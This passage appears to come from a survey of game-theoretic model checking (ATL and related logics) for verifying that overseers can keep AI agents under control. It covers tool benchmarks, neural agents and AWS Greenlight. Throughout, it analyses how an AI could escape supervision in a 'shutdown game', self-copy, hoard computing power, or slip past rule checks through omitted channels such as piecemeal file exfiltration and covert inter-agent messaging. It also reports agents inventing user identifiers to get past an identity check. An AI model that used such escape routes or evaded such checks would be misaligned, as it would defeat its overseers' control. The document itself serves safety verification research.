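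In Najib's example, two robots carry pallets from a left or a right loading bay and have to choose the same bay. Each bay supplies its own production line, which earns 4 per delivery. The environment can block the aisle before each delivery, which sends the robots through a recovery state where both lines lose 1, but it can't block the next attempt. If the environment blocks the aisle whenever it can, each delivery takes three steps. Alternating between the bays then earns each line 4 − 2 = 2 every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. Najib proves that no plan can guarantee both lines a higher average.

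Now suppose the robots must serve both bays infinitely often but maximize only the left line's average. Serving only the left bay earns that line 3 every three steps, an average of 1. The robots can get the same average while serving both bays by visiting the right bay ever more rarely, after 10 left deliveries, then 100, then 1,000. This takes unlimited memory, because a plan with finite memory would eventually repeat a cycle that contains a right delivery, which keeps the average below 1. Najib proves that finite-memory plans can always get arbitrarily close to the best average, though they may never reach it.

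If the left bay stands for collecting computing power and the right bay for an assigned task, an AI can do its task "infinitely often" and still collect as much computing power, on average, as one that never does the task. A designer can close this loophole by also requiring a minimum average for the task.

Long-run averages are a poor measure of hoarding because they ignore any finite part of a run. An AI that seizes a million units once and nothing afterward has a long-run average income of zero. The seizure would show up in the model that includes holdings in the state.

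Checking the logic is 2EXPTIME-complete with one kind of weight, the same as ATL*. With several kinds, it is still 2EXPTIME-complete if strategies have finite memory, but the complexity for unlimited memory is open.

### Degrees of "always"

Robust ATL keeps the ordinary game and changes the truth values. Murano and colleagues distinguish five degrees to which a coalition can enforce "always p":

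| Degree | What the coalition can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p at every step |
| 0111 | p at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | p at infinitely many steps |
| 0001 | p at least once |
| 0000 | none of these |

In the shutdown game, neither player can enforce G not-free from the state free in plain ATL. In robust ATL, the AI gets 0111 because it can return to supervised and always work from then on. The overseer gets 0000 because the AI can stay at free forever. For an agent that gathers resources, p could be "the AI holds at least ten units". The degrees would distinguish an AI that can eventually hold that many permanently from one that can only keep regaining them.

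The degrees also change what "if ... then" requires. One example is the requirement that if the overseer always responds to alarms, then the AI always stays supervised. In ordinary logic, a single missed alarm makes the condition false, so the requirement holds whatever the AI does. In the robust version, if the overseer responds to all but finitely many alarms, the AI must still be supervised at all but finitely many steps.

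Checking robust ATL takes polynomial time, and checking robust ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the extra truth values don't raise the complexity class of either logic. But the truth values don't measure how long or how serious a violation is. An AI that is unsupervised for one step gets the same value, 0111, as one that is unsupervised for a million steps, if both stay under supervision afterwards.

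## How large are the models that tools can check?

The usual tool for ATL is MCMAS, an open-source model checker from Imperial College London. Users describe each agent in ISPL, a small programming language, and MCMAS builds the game from these descriptions. It checks formulas in ATL and CTL and formulas about what agents know, and it can return a run that shows why a formula is true or false.

Like the older checker MOCHA, MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the model's variables that stores any repeated part only once. For the 20 shutdown games running side by side, the diagram of "copy 7 is not free" needs at most two questions. This works well if the sets have a regular pattern. The diagram of a set with no pattern can be nearly as long as a list of its states, and a bad order of questions can make the diagram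 of a simple set very large.

Binary decision diagrams help less when agents can't see everything. According to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023), MCMAS then goes through all the uniform strategies, and a game usually has many more strategies than states.

Until 2025, anyone who wanted to check full ATL* on infinite runs had to use an extension called MCMAS-SL[1G]. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano (2015), in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*, built it for SL[1G], which contains ATL*, and tested it on a scheduler that shares a resource among several processes. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, used the same benchmark to compare MCMAS-SL[1G] with their own tool, ATL*AS. The formula requires the following of every process P:

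```
⟨⟨P⟩⟩G(waiting → F not-waiting)
```

A process that gives up also stops waiting, so the formula doesn't require that every process gets the resource.

| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] | ATL*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 seconds | 0.94 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 4 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 113 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 17 hours | 21 seconds |

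Each extra process slightly more than doubles the number of states but multiplies the running time of MCMAS-SL[1G] by at least 14. With six processes, ATL*AS is about 2,800 times faster. The paper's text gives a speedup of up to four orders of magnitude, which is more than its figures show.

### Finite and infinite runs

For infinite runs, ATL*AS turns the goal into a deterministic automaton and pairs the automaton's states with those of the game. Each automaton state has a number, and a run succeeds or fails depending on whether the smallest number that keeps recurring is odd or even. The result is a two-player game called a parity game. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the speedup to a newer translation that produces smaller automata, a faster algorithm for parity games, and a simpler logic.

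ATL*AS can also check games that end. An AI agent that may take at most 50 steps on a task produces only finite runs, and an ordinary finite automaton is enough to check them. The checker starts with every pair of game state and automaton state except those where the game is over and the automaton hasn't accepted. It then applies ATL's shrinking loop, which removes pairs from which the coalition can't keep the game inside the set.

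This method counts a run that never ends as a success for the coalition. Suppose off is the only final state of the shutdown game. If the overseer always looks away, the game never ends, so no finished run violates G not-free. The checker then reports that the overseer can enforce G not-free, even though the AI can escape. A modeler therefore has to make sure every run ends, for example with a step limit.

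Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared two versions of the finite-run checker on a game in which agents change a counter and a coalition tries to bring it to its maximum. The explicit version, which lists the states one by one, took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic version, which uses decision diagrams, handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half on the same desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The counter's very regular structure probably suits decision diagrams.

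A second experiment kept the game at about 1,000 states and made the formula longer. The formula required the coalition to bring the counter to a series of values, with n nested conditions. The running time grew linearly up to n = 11 and exponentially from n = 12 on. ATL*AS runs three programs at once to build automata and uses the first result. Without running them in parallel, it would already have failed at n = 17. The longest formula it could check had n = 18, because all three programs ran out of resources from n = 19 on.

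The checker for infinite runs was often several orders of magnitude slower than the symbolic checker for finite runs, and the gap was widest for long formulas. Automata for finite runs tend to be far smaller than their worst case, while those for infinite runs often stay large. The figure of three million states therefore applies to a short goal in a game that ends, and is weak evidence of how large a model tools can check when the requirement is that an overseer keep control forever.

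### An attacker and two defenders

The most realistic test of ATL*AS is a computer network with five servers, one attacker and two automated defenders who share a budget. At each step the attacker can scan a server, break into it or raise its own access rights there. The defenders can monitor a server, remove malicious programs or restore the server to a clean state, and each action uses part of the budget. The state records the attacker's position and access rights, the remaining budget, the time step, six warning flags per server, and how suspicious each defender is of each server. These variables have more than 10¹⁹ combinations, but play reaches only a small fraction of them.

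The formula for the attacker was ⟨⟨Attacker⟩⟩FG compromised_1. On a finite run, FG means the condition holds at the end. Checking it took less than an hour on models with more than a million states.

A second formula, ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised_1, is true if the defenders can make sure that the attack has failed at the end. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tried different budgets for a ten-step attack and found that the smallest budget with which the defenders could do this was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule that turns warning flags into suspicion.

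Real defenders would see only the flags of the servers they monitor, but ATL*AS assumes that everybody sees the whole state. The model compensates by allowing a defender to take drastic action on a server only if its suspicion is high enough. But the defenders still choose among the allowed actions as if they knew where the attacker was, so real defenders following the same rules may need more than the calculated budget. The assumption is safer for the attacker's formula, since seeing the whole state can only help the attacker.

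### Checking a smaller model

A tool can replace a large model with a smaller one instead of storing it more compactly. Jamroga and Kurpiewski list three methods that work for agents with partial sight, namely partial-order reduction, bisimulation and abstraction. STV, a strategic-ability model checker developed by researchers in Warsaw, has included the first two since 2021.

Partial-order reduction applies when agents act one at a time. If ten agents each have one private step to take, they can take them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 states and all end in the same one. A checker that follows a single order visits only 11 states. The reduction is valid only if the order doesn't affect whether the formula is true, which rules out formulas that use the operator X or depend on a fact that is true only in a skipped state. It also wouldn't help with the most important moves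 in the shutdown game, because the result of copying depends on whether the overseer is watching at that moment.

Bisimulation lets a checker merge states from which the same things can happen. Suppose the model splits the "supervised" state into two versions that differ only in the typeface of the AI's reports. If no formula mentions typefaces, merging the two versions doesn't change whether any formula is true. When agents can observe only part of the state, their observations in the merged states must also match. Merging loses no accuracy, but it only helps if the model contains such duplicates.

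Abstraction also merges states that behave differently, so the checker may return "unknown". Suppose we merge supervised and free into one state, "on", and check ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off. A pessimistic check gives the overseer only the powers it has in both original states, while an optimistic check gives it every power it has in either. If the pessimistic check succeeds, the formula is true, and if the optimistic check fails, it is false. At "on", stopping the AI works from supervised but not from free, so the pessimistic check fails, the optimistic one succeeds, and the result is "unknown". The checker then refines the model by splitting the state that caused this result. In this small game, that restores the original model, but in a large one a few splits may be enough to decide the formula. With the 20 shutdown games, a formula about copy 7 needs only the three states of that copy.

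*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) treats this kind of abstraction as a special case of a version of ATL* with more than two truth values, and shows that checking time grows only linearly with the number of truth values. "Unknown" is also the right answer when a checker explores runs only up to a fixed length, since an event that hasn't happened yet may happen later. The paper also describes an earlier three-valued method for perfect recall, for which no complete algorithm exists. That method approximates perfect recall by giving the agents a bounded memory.

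### Upper and lower approximations

STV avoids searching through uniform strategies by running two easier checks. Roughly, the upper approximation tests whether the coalition could enforce the goal with perfect information. If it couldn't, the answer is no. The lower approximation runs a stricter version of the growing loop, which adds a group of states that look alike to the agent only if a single move works from all of them. If the loop reaches the present state, the answer is yes. Both checks are fast, but if the first succeeds and the second fails, the result is inconclusive.

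The lock with 100 codes shows how this happens. With perfect information, the agent opens the lock immediately from any locked state, so the upper approximation succeeds. The lower approximation fails because no single code works in all 100 locked states. The two approximations therefore can't establish the correct answer, which is that a memoryless agent has no plan for opening the lock that it knows will work.

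How often the method gives an answer depends heavily on the model. Jamroga and Kurpiewski tested it on randomly generated games with one agent. When only a few states looked alike, it gave an answer for half of the games with 10 states, a fifth of those with 100, and none of those with 1,000. It never gave an answer on their models of an air-pollution-monitoring drone with a faulty positioning system.

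### A network of honest and malicious AI agents

The same method worked every time in a model of AI agents. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, studied a proposed design in which every person has an AI assistant and the assistants learn from each other without a central server. In the STV model, an honest agent gathers data, trains its own AI model and passes it around a ring. An agent that receives an AI model can accept or reject it, and if it accepts, it ends up with the higher of the two models' qualities.

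They added one of two attackers. The "man in the middle" intercepts models and passes them on to other agents. The "impersonator" is an infected assistant that doesn't train at all but can lie about the quality of the model it shares. For the attacker I and a quality level k, they checked two formulas:

- ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → every honest agent's quality is at most k)
- ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → some honest agent's quality is at most k)

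In every completed test, the first formula was false and the second true. So the attacker can hold back at least one honest agent but has no strategy that is sure to hold back all of them. The paper's discussion attaches these conclusions to the wrong formulas. It also claims that the design guarantees at least one good model, which doesn't follow, because the attacker's inability to keep all models bad doesn't mean that the honest agents can make sure one is good. The check covers only memoryless attackers.

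| Agents | States (impersonator) | Transitions | Time for the first formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 2.5 minutes |
| 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 7.2 hours |
| 6 | | | over the 8-hour limit |

Building the model with five agents took another 2.2 hours. The computer was a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory.

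These agents are very simple. Training is a loop that raises a counter. Too little data gives an incomplete model, and too much gives an overtrained one. The formal model contains no learning algorithm or neural network, so the results concern the protocol by which the assistants exchange models. Kurpiewski and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### One component at a time

Most of the states in such models come from combining the agents. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined model. Suppose an overseer can keep the AI from escaping as long as a camera feed works. We can check the overseer's ability assuming the feed always works, then check separately that the camera system guarantees this. If both checks succeed, the overseer can prevent an escape in the full system.

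*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) proves that assume-guarantee reasoning is sound for coalitions of agents with partial sight. Each member has its own goal and an assumption about its neighbors, written as an automaton. If every member can enforce its goal under its assumption, and its neighbors satisfy that assumption, the coalition can enforce all the goals together. The rule also holds for agents with perfect recall. For these agents, checking a whole coalition is undecidable in general, but checking one agent at a time is decidable, so the rule can settle some cases.

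Some true claims cannot be proved by checking each agent separately under assumptions about its neighbors. Two trains that share a tunnel can agree to take turns, so together they can ensure that each passes through infinitely often. Neither can ensure this alone, since the other may block the tunnel, and no assumption about the neighbors changes that. A second rule allows groups of agents as components. It can prove every true claim, but only because the group may be the whole coalition, in which case the checker must solve the full problem.

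In experiments by Mikulski and colleagues, robots in a factory had to keep their batteries charged until at least one package reached the storage area. The researchers guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so the others only had to avoid running out of energy. The times are for STV's approximations.

| Robots | Places in the factory | Starting energy | Whole model | By components |
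|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8,170 states, inconclusive | 1,356 states, yes in under 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 550,000 states, out of time | 27,000 states, yes in 3 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | 440,000 states, yes in 58 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | out of memory | 520,000 states, out of time |

Splitting the problem also made inconclusive answers conclusive. According to Mikulski and colleagues, the approximations work fairly well for single agents but poorly for coalitions. In a second experiment, the robots had to work in pairs, and each component was also a pair. The approximations remained inconclusive, but a direct search for strategies handled six robots, with 580,000 states, in 0.36 seconds. With eight robots, the check ran out of time.

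Someone has to find the assumptions and divide the goal by hand. This requires understanding why the system works, and a wrong guess does not settle whether the system meets the goal.

### Improving a plan that sees too much

Jamroga and Kurpiewski propose an algorithm that first computes a winning strategy for perfect information, which is easy. The agent usually can't carry out this strategy because it contains conflicts, meaning pairs of states that look the same to the agent but where the strategy prescribes different moves. The algorithm goes through the groups of look-alike states and changes moves to remove conflicts, as long as the changes don't make new states reachable. It also looks for changes that shrink the set of reachable states without adding conflicts. It stops when it finds no further improvement or runs out of time.

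If no conflicts remain, the strategy is uniform and the answer is yes. If some remain, the question is still open, but the user has a strategy that wins with perfect information and has fewer conflicts than before. An overseer couldn't follow it exactly, since it depends on differences the overseer can't see.

The algorithm did best when few states look alike. In random games with n states, where each group of look-alike states had at most log₂ n members, it found a uniform strategy every time, up to 1,000 states. DominoDFS, an earlier search method, exceeded its 90-second limit on all random games with 100 or more states. When groups could contain up to a tenth of all states, the algorithm succeeded in only 10% to 20% of games, though it removed about 40% of the conflicts. It succeeded in 60% of cases for a single drone, with up to 10,648 states, and in 40% of cases for two drones, with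 31,122 states. DominoDFS did better on the smaller single-drone models (330 states), finding a winning strategy in 90% of cases, but it ran out of time on the larger ones.

Each percentage comes from ten games or fewer. Jamroga and Kurpiewski left out games without a winning strategy under perfect information, about 30% of the random ones. For the remaining failures, nobody knows whether a uniform strategy existed. The method also handles only goals of the form "reach p", and it improves a coalition's strategy only one member at a time.

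### Letting a language model propose the plan

A plan is much easier to check than to find. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, apply this to natural strategies, which are short lists of rules that a person could follow. The number of candidate plans of complexity k is at most roughly cᵏ² × aᵏ, where c is the number of symbols available for conditions and a is the number of moves. With eight symbols, three moves and k = 5, this bound is about 10²⁵.

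In their method, the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B proposes a plan from a prompt containing the game, the coalition, the goal and the complexity limit. Aruta and colleagues didn't train it for this task. VITAMIN, an open-source checker for multi-agent systems, then verifies that the plan uses only permitted moves, stays within the complexity limit and achieves the goal whatever the other agents do. If the plan fails, the language model gets a description of the error and tries again.

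A "yes" from this method is therefore as reliable as VITAMIN itself. VITAMIN also checks whether the coalition could enforce the goal with an ordinary ATL strategy. If it couldn't, no natural strategy can work either, so a "no" is certain. If it could, the language model may have missed a natural strategy that exists.

Five experts and an automatic procedure that varied their examples produced 4,211 small games with formulas. On 1,411 of them, Aruta and colleagues count 92% of the method's results as right. In 41 cases the language model proposed a plan that VITAMIN rejected, and in 72 it found no plan although an ordinary ATL strategy existed. Some of those 72 answers may have been correct, because a goal can be achievable but not with a plan that short. However, the count leaves out 51 games where the language model's answer was cut off at the length limit, and counting these as failures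 lowers the figure to about 89%.

The language-model method took about 200 seconds on the largest game, which had 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a complexity limit of 100. NatSTV, an existing tool that searches exhaustively, took 0.8 seconds for 6 states but more than five minutes for 12, and timed out at 14. These times are not directly comparable, because the tools ran with different complexity limits and NatSTV's search also covers the cases where no plan exists. Aruta and colleagues give only the running time for the largest games, so it is unclear how often the language model finds a plan at that size. The whole game also has to fit into the prompt, which limits the size of the games the method can handle.

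This division of labor suits claims about what people can do, such as "the overseer has a short plan that prevents every escape", because one verified plan is enough to prove them. It can't show that an AI is unable to escape, because a language model may miss an escape plan that exists. Proving that the AI can't escape requires the exact ATL check, which covers every plan.

### The largest reported models

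| Tool and method | Logic | Largest reported model | Time | Year of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | SL[1G] | 257 states, 6 processes | 17 hours | 2025 |
| ATL*AS, explicit | ATL*, finite runs | nearly 500,000 states | over 27 hours | 2025 |
| ATL*AS, symbolic | ATL*, finite runs | over 3 million states | under 1.5 hours | 2025 |
| ATL*AS, symbolic, network attack | ATL*, finite runs | over 1 million states, 3 agents | under 1 hour | 2025 |
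| ATL*AS, parity games, scheduler | ATL*, infinite runs | 257 states, 6 processes | 21 seconds | 2025 |
| STV, approximations | ATL with partial sight | 93.6 million states, 5 agents | 7.2 hours | 2023 |
| STV, by components | ATL* with partial sight | 580,000 states, 6 robots | 0.36 seconds | 2023 |
| Improving a perfect-information plan | ATL with partial sight, "reach p" only | 31,122 states, 2 drones | 1 minute for the improvement | 2023 |
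| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | ATL with natural strategies | 50 states, coalition of 11 agents | about 200 seconds | 2026 |

The largest number in the table comes from a method that may return no answer, run on a server with about 60 times the memory of the desktop that ran ATL*AS. The 580,000 states for the factory robots come from checking components, and the combined model didn't fit into memory. The times don't cover the same work either, since the time for STV's approximations leaves out the hours spent building the model.

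The formulas differ even more, since reaching a counter's maximum is a plain reachability goal, while the scheduler's condition must hold infinitely often. The states also represent different things, as most states in the counter game differ only in a number, while each state in the network of AI assistants combines the situations of five agents. The tests vary much less in number of agents than in number of states, since no test with a stated number of agents has a coalition larger than eleven.

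## Do such checks reach neural networks and language-model agents?

The tools in the last section work on agents whose rules are written as a table or a short program. A neural network's behavior comes instead from numbers set during training, thousands in a small network and billions in a language model. Many networks also take measurements such as altitude as inputs. A game with such measurements has infinitely many states, so a checker can't list them all, and the loops that check ATL may never reach a fixed point.

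### Two pilots with neural advisers

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), present VENMAS, which they believe is the first tool for checking strategic abilities in systems with neural components. In their models, a neural network handles perception and ordinary rules then determine which moves the agent may make, so the network is only part of the agent's policy. VENMAS checks whether a coalition A can bring about an outcome φ at step k, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏφ. Without a limit on steps, the problem is undecidable for such systems.

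In the test case, two aircraft approach each other. Every second, each pilot gets advice from a collision-avoidance system and chooses between two accelerations that fit the advice. The system uses nine neural networks, one for each piece of advice it may have given a second earlier. Each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 nodes and nine outputs, or about 13,000 parameters. The formula ⟨⟨pilot 1⟩⟩Xᵏ safe is true if pilot 1 can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in altitude after k seconds, whatever pilot 2 does.

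The method relies on the simplicity of the nodes. Each one passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero, so it is either on or off, and in both cases it computes a linear function. VENMAS can therefore describe a whole network with linear equations and inequalities plus a yes-or-no variable for each node. Such a list of constraints is called a mixed-integer linear program. The check then has three steps:

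1. VENMAS looks for a counterexample, meaning a starting position from which pilot 2 can answer every choice of pilot 1 so that the aircraft are still too close at step k.
2. Pilot 2 needs an answer to each of pilot 1's two accelerations, so the program contains a separate copy of the next state for each. There are 2 copies after one step and 32 after five.
3. A standard solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution describes a counterexample. If there is none, the formula is true from every starting position in the chosen range.

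Times are in seconds on a desktop computer, with a limit of one hour. The columns give the other aircraft's initial altitude relative to pilot 1.

| Steps | 30 feet below | 10 feet above | 50 feet above | 90 feet above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.6 | 9.2 |

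A second version, which splits the problem into many small programs, cut the 303 seconds to 59 but never got past three steps.

In these tests the aircraft are 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so even the longest check covers only the first fifth of the encounter. VENMAS also allows strategies that prescribe different moves in situations the pilot can't tell apart, so its results may include abilities that no real pilot could use, as with the overseer who couldn't see which server the copy was on.

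*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to systems with arbitrarily many agents of this kind. This is relevant to an AI that can start copies of itself, because an ordinary game model fixes the number of players in advance. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends the approach to neural agents with memory. Its specifications are in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators X, F, G and U but no way to express what an agent can enforce.

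### Language models as unpredictable components

The nine aircraft networks together have about 118,000 parameters. Qwen3-32B, the language model that proposed plans in the last section, has about 32 billion, roughly 270,000 times as many, and solvers cannot currently handle a model that large.

One alternative is to check the agent without representing the language model's internals. An agent built on a language model also contains an ordinary program, often called the orchestration layer, that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. This program can have few states. A system called AgentVerify describes the program as a finite-state machine and treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may return any output at any time.

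Suppose the program deletes a file only after a person approves the deletion. Its states are *waiting*, *approved* and *deleted*. The language model can request a deletion at any time, but the program refuses while it is in the *waiting* state. A checker only has to confirm that no run reaches *deleted* without passing through *approved*, which takes almost no time. The result holds for every possible policy of the language model. In ATL, this result is a claim about the empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩.

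This treats all choices alike, whoever makes them. The person's approval and the model's request are both just reasons why the machine may go to one state or another. That is enough to show that no file is deleted without approval, but not that the person can always prevent a deletion, because this depends on which choices the person makes.

In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues looked for such claims in 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. Thirteen of the studies use some form of temporal logic. Only two verify systems with several agents, and neither uses ATL or ATL*. One checks how a language model divides tasks among a team of robots, using LTL on a single automaton for the whole team. The survey lists the other, AgentVerify, once under LTL and once under CTL, while Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language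 Model Systems* (2026) describes it as using LTL. Neither LTL nor CTL can express what one agent can enforce against another.

Three of the survey's authors repeated its search and found ten relevant papers it had missed, plus a newer one, on translating ordinary language into strategic temporal specifications, that appeared after the original search ended. But Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, report a similar gap for negotiation. As far as they know, nobody has used model checking of strategic logics to test whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. They check each message as an agent sends it, because proving something about every possible negotiation would take too long for a live system.

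Their experiments also bear on rational verification, which assumes that agents pursue their goals well. In one type of sealed-bid auction, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others bid. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 such auctions with each of two language models. The first model bid its true value every time, while the second did so in 3.3% of trials but usually came close. A proof about rational bidders would therefore describe the first model but only approximate the second.

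Computational complexity may be one reason ATL is rare here. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking ATL becomes undecidable for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, which they consider the realistic case because language-model agents don't see each other's reasoning. However, an evaluator can merge a group of AIs into one player, for which the problem is decidable. For perfect information, they list the complexity as polynomial in the number of agents. This is too optimistic, because it is polynomial only in the size of the full table of moves, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

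Scale is also a problem for the simpler logics. According to the survey, verified systems of this kind handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds. AgentProof checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule that a person must approve certain steps. But AgentProof needs the whole workflow in advance, and most deployed agents plan as they go.

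### Checking each action: AWS Greenlight

A tool can check each action when an agent attempts it instead of predicting the agent's plan. Greenlight, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) made available in preview in December 2026, works this way. The natural place for controls is the program that carries out a language model's tool calls because, as AWS noted when explaining an earlier service, the model can't affect the outside world directly.

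Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how Greenlight works:

1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the customer's team decides which connections to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from materials that the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
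3. A reasoning program looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and accepts or rejects it.
5. Software outside the agent checks every tool call against the approved rules and blocks violations. The agent can't change or bypass the rules.

In a game model, a rule enforced this way removes one of the agent's available moves, so it is stronger than an input-output rule that an AI may or may not obey. The remaining game still has to be checked because the agent may reach the same result with other moves.

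One example Amazon gave for the earlier service is a rule that blocks refunds of more than $1,000. Suppose the rule checks only the amount of each refund, the agent can issue several refunds to one customer, and nobody interrupts it.

| Claim | With the rule in force |
|---|---|
| The agent never issues a single refund above $1,000 | true |
| The agent can't make sure that one customer receives more than $1,000 | false, because it can issue two refunds of $600 |
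| A manager can always stop the agent before it spends $10,000 | depends on the manager's moves, which the rule doesn't mention |

The company can repair the second line with a rule about the running total, but someone has to notice the gap first. An ATL check would find it. The search for paths in step 3 comes closer to such a check. If no path leads to a resource, no combination of moves reaches it, which is a stronger guarantee than that the agent can't force its way there. Greenlight doesn't yet support systems with several agents, though AWS plans to add this. Until then, it may separately approve two agents that could leak files together.

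ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports the case that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made for the approach. He said that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (more precisely, 37%). With Greenlight, he said, the logic proves that there is no "way an agent can break a specified rule". This is plausible for a rule about tool calls if every call passes through the checker. Garman also said that there is no chance of misinterpretation. A proof can't guarantee this, because a language model drafts the rules and the proof covers only the rules as written.

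Older models often got such translations wrong. In the benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated English descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2%. For translations into LTL, between 44% and 86% of formulas were correct, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities. Newer models may do better, and Greenlight asks people to approve each rule, but a formula with valid syntax and the wrong meaning is hard to spot.

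Blocking can work very well for the actions that a rule covers. A system called Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with time-ordered rules from 83.7% to 100%. It also raised the model's task success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%, because it makes the model generate a permitted tool call instead of a forbidden one. In another experiment, a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they tried other routes, such as making up user identifiers to get past an identity check. This experiment used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated it.

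### What is a proof worth if the model omits a move?

AWS vice president Shawn Bice said that Greenlight should make it possible to verify all combinations of an agent's actions "within a specified model", according to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*. That qualification matters for every method in this area. For example, in the shutdown game with a firewall that blocks copying, the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G not-free is true, and a checker proves it at once. The proof is correct for that model, but it doesn't rule out the real AI getting free if it can also send its files out in small pieces through an error-reporting service that the model leaves out.

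Not every verdict is equally fragile. Suppose the table is right except that one player has an additional move that it omits.

| Verdict from the incomplete table | The AI has the extra move | The overseer has the extra move |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can keep the AI from escaping | may be wrong | still right |
| The AI can't force an escape | may be wrong | still right |
| No run leads to an escape | may be wrong | may be wrong |
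| The AI can force an escape | still right | may be wrong |

Giving a player an extra move never removes that player's abilities, because the player can ignore it, but the move can defeat another player's strategy. An omitted AI move can therefore overturn each of the three reassuring verdicts but not the alarming one. Proving safety requires a complete list of the AI's possible moves, whereas one attack the AI can actually carry out is enough to prove danger.

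Omissions of this kind happen in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating. A model that treated the agents as isolated would not have included communication among their possible moves.

Modelers can guard against underestimating an AI by giving it more power in the model than they think it has. If they merge all the AIs into one player that sees everything, secret messages between them make no difference, because the merged player already has all the information. Similarly, if they treat a language model as a component that may return any output, the check covers every output. However, an AI with too much power in the model fails checks that the real AI would pass, so a designer may reject a safe system. These precautions also cover only the channels that are in the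 model. A tool that runs arbitrary commands, for example, may appear in the table as a single move but allow thousands of different actions.

### The case for verified world models

Some researchers think the answer is to invest in much better models. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of high-stakes AI systems build a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the shutdown game, the table is the world model, a formula such as G not-free is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier.

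One argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, whereas a test of 999 steps can't rule out an AI that misbehaves at the 1,000th. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so developers could let a powerful AI that they don't trust search for the proof, and rely only on a small program that checks it. Experts can also inspect the world model and debate whether its assumptions are right, which they can't do with the weights of a network.

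Andrew Dickson raises several objections to this program in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, so they can't give strong guarantees about the physical world, only about approximations of it over short periods. The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is consistent with this point, because it is explicitly relative to the world model and can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty. Engineers already rely on approximate models when they certify bridges and aircraft, but the comparison is weaker for an AI that might look for the places where the model is wrong.

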